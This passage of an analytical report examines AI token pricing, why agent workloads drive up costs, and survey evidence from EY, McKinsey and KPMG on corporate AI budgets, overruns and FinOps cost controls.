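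Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same base prices but different costs in the example. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku when the input is longer than 100,000 tokens, and the agent's history exceeds that length in the last four steps. Those steps account for about 40% of the cost. Agents face these surcharges more often than chatbots because agents' histories keep growing.

Prices have mostly fallen since EY's survey. After the July cuts to Luna and Terra that CIO Dive reported, OpenAI released newer versions of both that cost even less. GPT-6 Luna costs half as much for input as GPT-5.6 Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the same basic price as Fable 5 but cut the price of reused input by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November,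 Anthropic and OpenAI both lowered the basic prices of their top models from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40.

For agents, cuts in the price of reused input matter more than cuts in the basic price. The input in the 50-step example would have cost $3.92 with Claude Fable 5 in June and costs $1.43 with Fable 5.2, a fall of 63%, although the basic price fell by only 20%.

The Free Press Journal reported Anthropic's estimate that, after the September cut, Fable 5.1 would cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work and up to 45% less for work that relies heavily on agents, mostly because reused input became cheaper. If the 75% cut in the price of reused input explained all of those savings, reused input would have made up about a third of the bill for typical work and up to 60% for agent-heavy work. Before the cut, customers with many agents may therefore have been spending more than half their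 money on having the model reread earlier input.

Some prices have gone up. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half the price in the table until 30 November. The introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, is due to double on 1 January 2027. From 12 January, Google Cloud will also charge for storing input for reuse with Gemini 4 Neon. A company that based its 2027 budget on autumn prices would have to revise it.

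### The same ability and the newest model

Estimates of how fast token prices are falling vary widely. Barrington says they are down about 98% since early 2024. McKinsey cites a nearly 300-fold drop, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, by the end of 2024. Bain says prices fall about tenfold with each generation of models, but its own figures show token costs only halving in 2025.

Much of the difference comes from what each figure holds constant. McKinsey's, which comes from Stanford's AI Index, holds ability constant. It is the lowest price of answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. That price falls very fast because each year smaller and cheaper models match the large ones of earlier years. Few companies get the full saving, because few want a model only as good as GPT-3.5. Bain observes that when a new model comes out, customers upgrade instead of keeping the old one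 and saving the money.

The price of the newest model has gone both up and down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 was much cheaper, but in June 2026 Anthropic introduced Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and then cut Fable 5's price in November.

At OpenAI, the price change depends on which model counts as GPT-5's successor. When Bai and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A company that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would pay 6.4 times as much for input and four times as much for output. If it moved to GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for everyday work, it would pay 60% more for new input, the same for output, and less for reused input ($0.10 per million tokens instead of $0.125). Both models are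 also much more capable than GPT-5.

This makes EY's premise easier to understand. An executive who says token prices are rising and an analyst who says they have collapsed can both be right if the executive's company always buys the latest model and the analyst is tracking the price of last year's capabilities. The company's bill may still be good value, because a better model can finish in one attempt what an older one failed to do in three, and the price per million tokens doesn't reflect that.

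### From subscriptions to the meter

A company with flat-fee AI subscriptions is largely protected from this. If its staff use ten times as many tokens, the provider bears the extra cost, at least until it raises the fee or limits use. Bai and colleagues explain that subscriptions work for chatbots because typical users consume a limited and fairly predictable number of tokens. This isn't true of agents, which can use a great many tokens even on a simple problem.

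Token costs also vary widely between users. Bain reports that the top 5% of users in a company often consume more tokens than the other 95% combined. As an invented example, suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 seats, or $30,000 in total. Fifty heavy users each consume $400 worth of tokens and the other 950 consume $10 worth each, so the provider roughly breaks even with $29,500 in token costs. If the heavy users then start running agents and consume ten times as much, the total rises to $209,500 and the provider loses almost $180,000 a month.

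Usage-based pricing passes that $209,500 to the customer. When the contract changes, the company's bill jumps to seven times its old level, even if its token use stays the same. Tokens per task had already risen, but only the provider could see it. The same change would have saved the company $500 before its heavy users turned to agents, and it would save a company with no heavy users much more.

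Soon after EY finished its fieldwork, Anthropic also moved its most capable model to usage-based billing. According to the software company Apidog, Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in its seat plans from 9 to 22 June. From 23 June, customers on those plans paid for the model with metered credits at the standard token prices.

OpenAI moved some large customers from charges based on the message and model to token rates. Bills already rose with use under the old system, but a short question could count the same as a request to analyse a 300-page contract. Under token rates, the longer request costs more. OpenAI also doubles the token price for its fast mode, adds 10% to process data in a chosen region and charges $10 per thousand web searches.

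Even careful customers may struggle to forecast a metered bill. To illustrate what its agents cost, Anthropic describes a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used well over a million tokens on an average problem. A finance department that budgeted from Anthropic's example could be off by a large multiple. This makes it less surprising that Uber's coding assistant reportedly used up a year's AI budget in four months.

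Bai and colleagues expect usage-based pricing to remain the most practical option until someone can predict the cost of a task more reliably. Some of the concern that EY measured may come from the switch to this kind of pricing, because a company that has just started to receive metered bills has good reason to worry about its token use, regardless of the price per token.

### Is it a Jevons paradox?

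Barrington told TechNewsWorld that "cheaper compute just gets consumed faster". Economists call this the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper steam power would be worth using for more things.

A price cut raises total spending only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. In Bain's figures, the price halved and use grew 4.5 times, so spending more than doubled. If the lower price were the only cause, demand for tokens would be much more sensitive to price than demand for most goods.

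Lower prices weren't the only reason token use grew. Over the same period, models became able to do work they couldn't do before at any price, and companies moved from chatbots that answered questions to agents that carry out tasks. These changes would have increased token use even if prices hadn't fallen. Lower prices are an even worse explanation when a company upgrades to a more expensive model and then uses more tokens, since the price it pays per token has gone up.

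The term "Jevons paradox" may still fit, because Jevons's argument covered new uses of coal as well as more of the old ones, and agents may be the new use that cheap tokens made possible. At $20 per million tokens, the price of GPT-3.5-level ability before prices fell, the 50-step task would cost $59 without caching. Hardly anyone would pay that to fix a minor bug, but at $0.50, a company might let agents attempt every bug on its list.

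The Jevons paradox reasonably describes growth in the number of tasks, since companies hand over more tasks when each one costs less. It doesn't fit growth in tokens per task well, because most of that growth comes from agents rereading their own history and would happen at any price customers were willing to pay. If demand mainly responds to price, further price cuts will push bills up. If most of the growth comes from the move to agents, bills should level off once companies have made that move, and later price cuts should bring them down.

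## Whether companies are cutting, moving or expanding AI spending

The survey's detailed answers suggest that far more companies are moving or expanding their AI spending than cutting it. EY's second premise, that token costs make executives rethink their approach, holds whether a company whose AI bill grows faster than planned cuts its use of AI, moves the money to work where AI helps more, or accepts the larger bill.

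### What leaders reconsidered

EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) says that token use and its costs made 98% of organisations reconsider "their approach", but EY hasn't published the question behind that figure. TechInformed's wording, "some part of their approach", fits the answers better. TechInformed also gives the shares for four kinds of change that EY left out of the release. *Ponad 8 na 10 liderów firm obawia się kosztów korzystania z AI* (2026), a release from EY's Polish firm carried by infoWire.pl, adds two more, vendor pricing and budgeting.

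| What the organisation was reconsidering | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Vendors' pricing models | 37% |
| Investment priorities among business functions | 37% |
| Investment priorities among use cases | 35% |
| How it budgets for AI | 35% |
| Which employees get access | 32% |
| Where to host AI workloads | 30% |
| Scope of the rollout | 37% expanding, 15% reducing |
| Pace of the rollout | 29% speeding up, 15% slowing down |

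The shares add up to 302%, so leaders could evidently give several answers, and those who were reconsidering anything gave about three each.

No single answer reached 40%, but a long list of modest percentages can still produce a total near 100%. Suppose leaders had chosen each answer independently of the others. The share who chose nothing at all would be

0.63 × 0.63 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.68 × 0.70 × 0.48 × 0.56 ≈ 0.02

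The first six numbers are the shares of leaders who didn't choose each of the first six answers. The last two are the shares who reported no change in scope and no change in pace. On these assumptions, 98% of leaders would have chosen at least one answer, as EY reported. The match is partly luck, because real answers aren't independent. For example, a company that is reviewing vendors' prices is probably reviewing its budget too. EY doesn't say whether it calculated the 98% this way. Still, nearly all leaders can be reconsidering something even when no single change is common.

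Between 15% and 30% of leaders said their organisation was reducing the scope of its AI rollout, slowing it down or both, depending on how far the two groups overlap. At least 70% reported neither. At least 48% reported no change in scope, and at least 56% reported no change in pace. The 15% counted as reducing scope may include some who had only thought about it, since EY describes them as "considering" a reduction.

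Most of the other answers are about moving money. For example, a company that changes its priorities among functions might shift AI spending from marketing to software development without changing the total.

How much a company saves by restricting access depends on how it pays. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 users, 950 light users each used $10 of tokens a month, and 50 heavy users each used $4,000 once they ran agents. If the company paid $30 per seat, removing the light users' access would save $28,500 of its $30,000 bill. If it paid by the token, doing so would save $9,500 of $209,500, or less than 5%. Companies that have moved to usage-based pricing may therefore save little by restricting access unless they restrict their heaviest users.

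Companies can return to a fixed monthly bill by hosting AI models themselves. Suppose a company can run a freely downloadable model on its own servers for $20,000 a month, while a provider charges an average of $0.50 per million tokens for a similar model. The servers are cheaper only if the company uses more than 40 billion tokens a month, enough for about 13,000 of the 50-step coding tasks described earlier. A company near that level has good reason to reconsider where it runs its models, but one that mostly uses chatbots probably doesn't.

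It is less obvious why token costs would lead 37% of these organisations to expand. Some may have looked closely at their bills for the first time and found that certain uses were cheap for what they delivered. Others may have needed wider use to justify money already spent on licences and training. Some leaders whose organisations were expanding anyway probably said so without paying much attention to the part of the question about token costs.

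### Expected and actual spending

EY sees restraint in companies' AI spending. While 35% expected to be spending $10 million or more by 2026, 23% were. EY calls this gap a disconnect "between early hype and current fiscal reality".

Earlier waves had similar gaps. In spring 2024, EY found that 30% expected to reach that level within a year, but a year later it reported that 21% had done so. In the autumn 2024 wave, 34% planned to invest that much the following year, according to EY's *Artificial intelligence investments set to remain strong in 2025* (2024).

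EY's *AI-driven productivity is fueling reinvestment over workforce reductions* (2025) doesn't give the share of leaders whose organisations had invested $10 million or more in AI, but other results in the release allow an estimate. Among these leaders, 71% reported significant productivity gains, compared with 52% of those whose organisations had invested less and 57% overall. If x is the share with $10 million or more, then 71x + 52(1 − x) = 57, so x is about 26%. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 21% to 32%.

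| Wave | $10 million or more at the time | Expected a year later | Actual a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 16% | 30% | 21% |
| Autumn 2024 | 19% | 34% | About 26% (estimate) |
| Spring 2025 | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Leaders' forecasts were too high every time. The first was 9 points too high and the latest was 12, but that 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. For both of those years, predicting no change would have been more accurate. Because the first miss came before token costs were widely reported, over-optimism is a better explanation for most of the latest gap than new restraint, though token costs may have added a little.

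Leaders also seem to overestimate other effects of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on companies' use of AI, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% said it had contributed to a reduction (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

A change in who answered could also create a gap like EY's. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the 552 people who took part in both years. EY has published no such check. But the vendor used the same industry quotas in spring 2024 and spring 2025, so a different mix of industries can't explain the first miss, though a different mix of company sizes still could.

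The 2025 figures may not be directly comparable. EY reported how many organisations had "invested" $10 million or more, which sounds like a running total, and how many expected to be "spending" that much the next year, which sounds like an annual amount. This difference doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because a company that spends $10 million in a year has also invested at least that much in total. If the 23% is a running total, the share spending that much in a year can only be the same or lower.

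Total spending may still have grown, because the share of companies above a threshold can barely move while the companies already above it spend far more. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 21 spend $20 million each and 79 spend $2 million each, for a total of $578 million. A year later, 23 spend $50 million each and 77 spend $3 million each. The share above $10 million has risen by 2 points, as in EY's survey, but total spending has reached $1.38 billion, 2.4 times as much as the year before.

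### Total budget or IT budget

EY's other comparison is less reliable. EY says that 18% of leaders planned a year ago to commit half or more of their "total budget" to AI by now, and that 3% have done so. The 18% figure isn't in the spring 2025 release or in EY's full report on that wave, *Why agentic AI is a revolution stuck in an evolution*. The closest published figure comes from autumn 2025, when 19% expected to spend half or more of their "total IT budget" on AI the next year.

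The forecasts are almost the same under either label, including those for spending a quarter or more, just as EY reported 3% in both waves. In spring 2024, 50% of leaders expected to commit at least a quarter of their "total budgets" within a year, and in autumn 2025, 52% expected to commit that much of their "IT budget". The most likely explanation is that the vendor asked the same question throughout and EY described it inconsistently.

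The dollar amounts suggest that many respondents had something smaller than the total budget in mind. In spring 2024, half expected to give AI a quarter or more of the total budget, but only 30% expected to invest $10 million or more. At least 20% therefore expected to give AI a quarter or more of the budget but less than $10 million, which would require a total budget below $40 million. Some organisations with senior vice presidents are that small, but a fifth of the sample seems like a lot.

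EY's figures are high even as shares of IT budgets. In autumn 2025, 27% of its respondents said their organisation committed a quarter or more of its IT budget to AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 28% said theirs spent more than a tenth of its information and communication technology budget on AI. EY may have reached companies that are unusually committed to AI, or its respondents may have overestimated. Either way, the fall from 18% to 3% is poor evidence that companies held back on AI spending, because hardly any company was likely to give AI half of its budget.

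### Uber's four-month budget

Uber is the best-known case of a company using up its token budget early. According to press reports, it spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in about four months. It had kept a leaderboard of AI use, and it later limited each person to $1,500 a month per tool.

A company that spends a year's budget in four months is spending three times as fast as planned, on average. If its use is growing, it is spending even faster by the end. Suppose a company planned to spend $1 million a month, but its spending started at $0.8 million and doubled every month. It would spend $1.6 million in the second month, $3.2 million in the third and $6.4 million in the fourth, for a total of $12 million. The fourth month's spending would be more than six times the planned amount, and if the doubling continued, even a budget three times as large would soon run out.

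The leaderboard probably made the forecast worse. A ranking by use gives people a reason to use more tokens whether or not the work needs them, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". According to McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, the word is becoming an insult, and some companies have taken their leaderboards down. Uber's overrun therefore came partly from its success in encouraging staff to use AI.

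The limit of $1,500 a month per person for each tool is tight only for the heaviest users. It allows $18,000 a year for one tool and $36,000 for two. If an engineer costs the company $250,000 a year, $18,000 is about 7% of that cost, well above the 1% to 2% that Bain estimates companies spend on tokens in software engineering. At December 2026 prices, the 50-step coding task costs about $3 with GPT-6.2 Astra ($2 for input and $1 for output), so $1,500 would pay for about 500 such tasks a month.

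A limit like this can cut the bill sharply and still let spending grow later. Suppose 950 of a company's 1,000 engineers each use $300 worth of tokens a month and the other 50 each use $8,000. A monthly limit of $1,500 per engineer would reduce the bill from $685,000 to $360,000. But if the 950 lighter users later reached the limit too, the bill would rise to $1.5 million.

Uber's case looks like a bad forecast followed by rationing, rather than a retreat in which the company withdrew the tools from all or most of its staff. Uber has separately had doubts about whether the work was worth the money. A leader at a company in this position could truthfully tell EY both that token costs had made the company reconsider its approach and that it was expanding its use of AI.

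### How many companies are over budget

If McKinsey's figures are right, overspending like Uber's is common. McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, published on 20 July 2026, reported that 93% of respondents to one of the firm's surveys had exceeded their AI budgets. Some had spent a year's money within months and had to renegotiate contracts in a hurry.

McKinsey's Enterprise AI FinOps Survey covered only 75 respondents in five industries in May 2026, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*, so the 93% represents about 70 people. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 points, and the true share would still be very high. The sample's makeup is a greater concern than its size, because people who answer a survey on FinOps, the practice of tracking and controlling usage-based technology spending, probably work at companies with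 large AI bills.

The 93% figure also doesn't measure how far over budget these companies were. A company that budgeted $1 million counts the same whether it spent $1.05 million or $4 million. McKinsey reports that AI spending grows nearly fourfold as companies move from isolated projects to use across the whole business, so a budget based on a pilot could easily be far too low.

Other sources also report overruns. CIO Dive cites June data from Flexera, which sells software for managing technology costs, in which about three in five respondents reported a year-on-year increase in AI overspending. The headline *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* suggests that some companies have cut back.

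These overruns are consistent with EY's finding that spending fell short of expectations, because a company's budget can differ from the forecast its executive gives in a survey. For example, if a company budgeted $2 million for AI and spent $3 million, but a senior vice president had told EY a year earlier that it would be spending $10 million by now, it would be 50% over its budget and 70% below the forecast.

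### How many are limiting their use

Far fewer companies limit their use of AI than go over budget. In McKinsey's 2026 State of AI survey, about 20% of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey asked this only of people whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026, overlapping with EY's, and had 1,719 participants in 97 countries. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy.

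McKinsey's survey covers a broader group than EY's, including middle managers and employees without staff of their own, who may not know why their company limits a tool. Only 36% of participants worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. But McKinsey asked directly whether costs had limited use, so its answers are better evidence of restraint than the answers to EY's question about reconsidering. The share reporting such limits was similar in small and large organisations, and was highest in technology companies, at 25%.

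About one in ten respondents said costs had constrained their organisation's use of chatbots, and about the same share said so for agents and for coding agents. McKinsey calls a respondent's organisation a high performer if at least 5% of its operating profit comes from AI and it has seen "significant" value from AI. High performers were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. There were only 92 high performers, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that companies often run into cost limits because they use AI heavily and want to use more. 60% of all respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment over the next year.

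KPMG's survey of 2,145 senior leaders, published in June 2026, found more caution than EY's. Nearly half said their organisation had narrowed, delayed or paused deployments of AI agents after operating costs began to exceed the value produced, according to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026). The word "cut" in that title is too strong, since some of these organisations had only delayed a deployment.

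KPMG's 49% is more than three times the 15% of EY's respondents who were reducing the scope of their rollout, but EY asked about the whole rollout, and a company could apparently say yes in KPMG's survey because of a single troubled project. If a company runs ten agent projects and each has a 6.5% chance of costing more than it is worth, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The company could pause that project, continue the other nine and start five more.

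KPMG's figures support this reading, since planned spending was roughly flat. On average, leaders planned to invest $188 million in AI over the next twelve months, up from $186 million a quarter earlier. For the United States, KPMG (2026) reported an average of $202 million, down from $207 million, based on 204 leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The companies KPMG surveyed also plan to spend much more than most of EY's. Their average is about twenty times $10 million, a level that only 23% of EY's respondents had reached.

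KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) is subtitled "From deployment to value realisation", which is close to the headline EY chose a month later. Both firms sell AI advice, and they tell the same story using different data. However, KPMG's foreword describes the turn to value alongside a significant increase in businesses moving from experiments to active adoption, so the firm doesn't present value as a replacement for adoption.

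### Anthropic's revenue

If many companies had cut their AI use, it should have shown up in the revenue of the firms that sell tokens. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. EY had finished its fieldwork before the third quarter of 2026 began.

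Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so Anthropic added about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The smaller increase is consistent with customers starting to watch their bills, but also with Anthropic running out of easy new customers or with lower prices reducing what existing customers paid. Its September cut in the price of reused input would have reduced their bills for the last month of the quarter. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

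The twelvefold increase in Anthropic's revenue is hard to reconcile with a general cut in AI spending, and it fits well with the overruns that McKinsey and others describe. But one seller's revenue can't represent all AI spending. Anthropic may have taken customers from competitors, and some of its revenue comes from individuals and from software firms that resell its models inside their own products. Increased spending by a few very large customers could also mask cuts by many small ones.

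### EY's sixth wave

In EY's next survey wave, senior leaders "willingly accept higher overhead and slower rollouts" to protect their own data, govern autonomous systems and reduce their dependence on a single vendor, according to the summary of *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (2026), dated 8 December 2026. In the spring, leaders whose organisations were speeding up because of token costs outnumbered those slowing down by about two to one. If more companies have slowed since then, the summary attributes it to security and control.

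## How companies monitor and limit token use

In EY's spring survey, 82% of leaders at organisations investing in AI said their organisation was concerned about token use and its costs, but only 64% said it actively monitored token use and had clear budget limits. At least 18% were therefore at organisations that were concerned but lacked one or both of these controls.

The 64% figure counts leaders who said their companies both monitor and limit token use. A leader whose company tracks every token but doesn't limit spending should answer no, as should one whose company has a strict budget that nobody checks. EY published no separate figures for the two practices, so the share that monitors token use could be well above 64%.

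Managing token costs involves four tasks. A company has to track its spending, preferably before the invoice comes, attribute that spending to the team or task that caused it, and set a rule that stops or slows spending at some point. The fourth and hardest task is to work out what a finished result costs, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. For example, an insurer might know that it spent $200,000 on tokens last month, that $120,000 of this came from the claims department, and that the department's limit is $150,000, but still not know whether a correctly settled claim costs $4 or $40.

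### What the surveys counted

Surveys about different parts of managing AI costs get very different results. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) covers 204 leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Two thirds had dashboards for AI costs, but only 26% had full visibility of what their AI systems cost to run. EY's strategy consulting arm, EY-Parthenon, polled 1,200 chief executives in August and September, and 16% had both detailed, real-time visibility of AI costs and high confidence in the return (Neely, 2026, *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*). But in a survey by the FinOps Foundation (2026), an industry body for managers of technology spending, 98% of respondents said they were managing AI spending.

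| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Managing AI spending | 98% | 1,192 people in the FinOps community |
| Dashboards for AI costs | 66% | 204 leaders at large US companies |
| Active monitoring of token use and clear budget limits | 64% | About 529 US leaders |
| Cost review when approving AI projects | 61% | 204 leaders at large US companies |
| Standards for prompts or system design | 47% | 204 leaders at large US companies |
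| Usage or token budgets | 36% | 204 leaders at large US companies |
| Fully visible operating costs | 26% | 204 leaders at large US companies |
| Real-time visibility of costs and high confidence in the return | 16% | 1,200 chief executives |

Differences in wording probably explain most of the 28-point gap between EY's 64% and KPMG's 36%. Under EY's question, an ordinary annual AI budget could count as a clear limit, whereas KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) lists "usage or token budgets" as one measure among several. The gap is far too wide for chance. Timing, country and company size are also unlikely to explain it, because both firms surveyed American leaders in late April and May, and KPMG's large companies should, if anything, have more controls than EY's. Even the 36% may overstate hard limits, because a company can set a token budget and let people exceed it.

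At least 40% of the US leaders KPMG surveyed had a dashboard but lacked full visibility. One likely reason is that dashboards often cover only one supplier. McKinsey describes an organisation that found its AI costs spread across office assistants, contracts with model developers, AI features inside other software, experiments and purchases by individual departments. McKinsey, which sells help with this problem, estimates from its experience that companies often can't account for 20% to 30% of their AI spending.

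Usage-based pricing adds to the difficulty. Shrini (2026), the finance chief of an AI vendor, notes in *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver* that a pilot with a few hundred documents is a poor guide to the bill for all of them. Shrini also cites an EY poll of 100 British chief executives, 14% of whom had full, real-time visibility. With so few respondents, that is indistinguishable from the 16% in the larger poll.

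KPMG's slides give the 26% as the share whose costs are "fully visible today", but the press release describes this as "full, real-time visibility". The two descriptions differ because an invoice can show every cost a month late, and a live dashboard may show only one supplier's charges.

The share of leaders who say their AI operating costs are fully visible varies widely by industry. In separate KPMG samples of 100 leaders each, it was 54% in technology, 31% in banking, and 4% in asset management and private equity. A survey that includes many technology companies will therefore show much better cost control than one that includes many investment firms.

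EY-Parthenon's 16% has the same flaw as EY's 64% because it combines cost visibility with confidence in returns, so it excludes a chief executive who sees every cost but doubts the return. Another 56% reported reliable visibility of most costs and reasonable confidence in returns. The remaining 28% had less visibility or confidence, and that figure is a more useful measure of how many are struggling.

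KPMG's (2026) global survey of 2,145 leaders found that 15% of those with strong cost visibility reported an established return on investment, against 3% of those without. KPMG attributes the returns to cost controls, but the causation could easily run the other way. A company can't establish a return without knowing its costs, and one with older, more settled AI projects is likely to have both cost visibility and an established return. Visibility is also not enough on its own, since 85% of the leaders who had it reported no established return.

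### FinOps teams and the assignment of costs

FinOps began as a way to manage cloud computing bills, which also rise with use. The share of FinOps survey respondents who manage AI spending rose from 31% in 2024 to 63% in 2025 and 98% in 2026, according to the FinOps Foundation and CIO Dive. The respondents manage technology costs for a living, and *State of FinOps 2026* (FinOps Foundation, 2026) puts the cloud spending they represent at more than $83 billion a year, or about $70 million per respondent. The 98% figure doesn't measure how well they manage AI spending, and 58% named AI cost management as a skill their team needed. McKinsey estimates that only 20% to 25% of companies have mature FinOps for AI.

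To assign costs, a company can send all its requests through a gateway, a program that sits between staff and the models. The gateway labels each request with its team and project and records the tokens used. The company can then show each team what it used (showback) or charge the team's budget for it (chargeback).

Chargeback gives managers a reason to cut spending, sometimes even when that spending saves the company money overall. If a support team pays $5,000 a month for an agent that saves the sales team $20,000, the support manager gains by switching it off. Showback avoids this problem, but it relies on managers caring about costs that don't come out of their own budgets.

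Many companies do not yet monitor or limit their token use. Only one in five chief executives has created a separate budget line for AI, according to IDC's *The Token Is the New Budget Line* (2026), an article on the market research firm's marketing blog. AI vendors are partly responsible. Forrester's *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026* (2026) describes their billing transparency as immature and reports widespread uncertainty about pricing among the research firm's clients. The Linux Foundation has launched a Tokenomics Foundation to bring vendors and customers together on billing practices. Google Cloud, Microsoft and JPMorganChase are among its founding supporters.

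Some evidence suggests that overspending is often small. In an April survey of organisations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, IDC (2026) found that 61% had exceeded their 2025 budget for AI in the cloud, but 83% of those overruns were under 15%, so about one organisation in ten overspent by 15% or more. IDC credits early governance for this, but did not compare organisations with and without it. The figures predate the 2026 moves to usage-based billing.

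### Caps and stopping rules

A spending limit only works if the company can enforce it in time. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if costs passed approved limits. An automated process stuck in a loop at $500 an hour would cost $60,000 in five days. IDC mentions an unnamed hospital system that ran up more than $6 million in unplanned charges before its finance team found the source.

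Per-person caps such as Uber's limit the most a company can spend, and they are quick to enforce because the tool can stop working or ask for approval when someone reaches the limit. But they don't adjust when a person's needs vary from month to month. In a team of ten engineers with a cap of $1,500 each, one might need $6,000 to finish a large migration while the other nine use $500 each. The team would need $10,500 in total, well under its combined limit of $15,000, but the individual caps would block $4,500 of the migration work. A shared team limit would allow it, at the risk that one person's runaway agent uses up the whole team's budget.

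Caps also push people towards workarounds, such as personal accounts that the company can't see. Caps on employees don't limit agents that run automatically on a schedule, so those agents need their own limits.

Restricting access is cruder, because it also shuts out people who might have found a cheap and valuable use.

Companies can use approval processes to control token costs before incurring them, if reviewers ask for the right estimates. IDC recommends that every request for a new AI system include an estimated cost per million tokens. That figure can mislead unless the request also estimates how many tokens each task will use.

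For a single task, McKinsey recommends stopping rules that limit an agent's retries, tool calls and loops. These rules save money on hopeless tasks, but they waste money if they stop an agent that was about to succeed, so the right limit depends on how likely further spending is to finish the task. For example, an agent may have already spent $3 on a task that normally takes $1. If each further dollar gives it a 20% chance of finishing, the company can expect to pay another $5. If a fresh attempt costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, starting again costs about $1.67 on average. The $3 shouldn't affect the choice because it's spent either way.

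### Clearer instructions and less reasoning

How people describe a task to an agent affects its cost, though by less than some might hope. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) wrote twelve descriptions of each of five bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the collection Bai and colleagues also used. The fullest description had eight sections, including requirements, unusual cases and scenarios of the form "given this, when that happens, then this should follow". Others left sections out, one contained only the output of the failing tests, and another gave away the solution as a check on the method.

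An agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, worked from every description at three levels of reasoning effort, fifteen times each, for a total of 2,700 runs. Shortening the full description to a brief statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%. The effect ranged from 13% on one bug to 115% on another. The agent fixed the bugs about as often either way, so the extra money went toward working out details that a fuller description would have included.

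Removing most single sections made little difference. Leaving out the requirements, assumptions or success criteria, for example, lowered the cost by a few per cent at most. Only removing the concrete scenarios had a consistent effect, adding 7% to the number of steps. Raw test output was the least organised description, but it was the cheapest on four of the five bugs at low reasoning effort. Like the scenarios, it shows the agent exactly which cases must work. A company that wants to save tokens should probably ask for examples of correct behaviour before it asks for longer documents.

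A typical run cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at maximum effort, so a 30% saving is worth between 3 and 17 cents. At $100 an hour, about six seconds of an engineer's time costs 17 cents. Writing a full specification by hand just to save tokens therefore makes no sense for bugs like these, though it might for a long task that costs $50, or if the specification also improves the result.

Reasoning effort mattered far more, since the maximum setting cost almost five times as much as the lowest. On four of the five bugs, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs across all three settings combined, so its success rate at the lowest setting must have been at least 94%. For bugs this easy, most of the money spent on extra reasoning did not improve the results. Extra reasoning could help more on harder tasks, but a company can only find out by testing its own.

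No description made costs more predictable. When the agent repeated the same task with the same settings, its cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34 either way. But Smékal found that trial runs forecast costs better than asking a model to estimate its own use. A prediction based only on other bugs was typically off by 161%. One trial run on the bug itself, costing 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. To cover the average cost of a task in nine out of ten settings, a company would have to budget 1.9 times the prediction from a single trial. It could start from that figure to set a limit at which to stop the agent, adding some room for variation between runs.

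However, the trial run is an attempt at the task, and at low effort it usually fixed the bug. When it did, there was no need to know what the fix would have cost at maximum effort. The method seems most useful for tasks that recur in much the same form.

### Caching and shorter context

McKinsey says caching can cut the cost of repeated input by up to about 90%. The saving can be even larger at current prices, since reused input on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 97.5% less than new input. But many agents already get most of this saving. In Smékal's runs, 96.3% of input came from the cache, so a company with a similar setup has little left to gain. A cache can only reuse text up to the first difference, so a company whose software puts changing text, such as the time of day, at the start of every request could save a great deal by moving that text to the end.

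For the same reason, shortening an agent's history can cost more than it saves. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, rereading 100,000 cached tokens costs $0.02. If the software condenses them into a 50,000-token summary, the model has to process the summary as new input, which costs $0.20. Each later step then costs $0.01 instead of $0.02, so the agent would need 18 more steps to recover the extra $0.18, not counting the cost of writing the summary. The summary might also leave out a detail the agent needs later.

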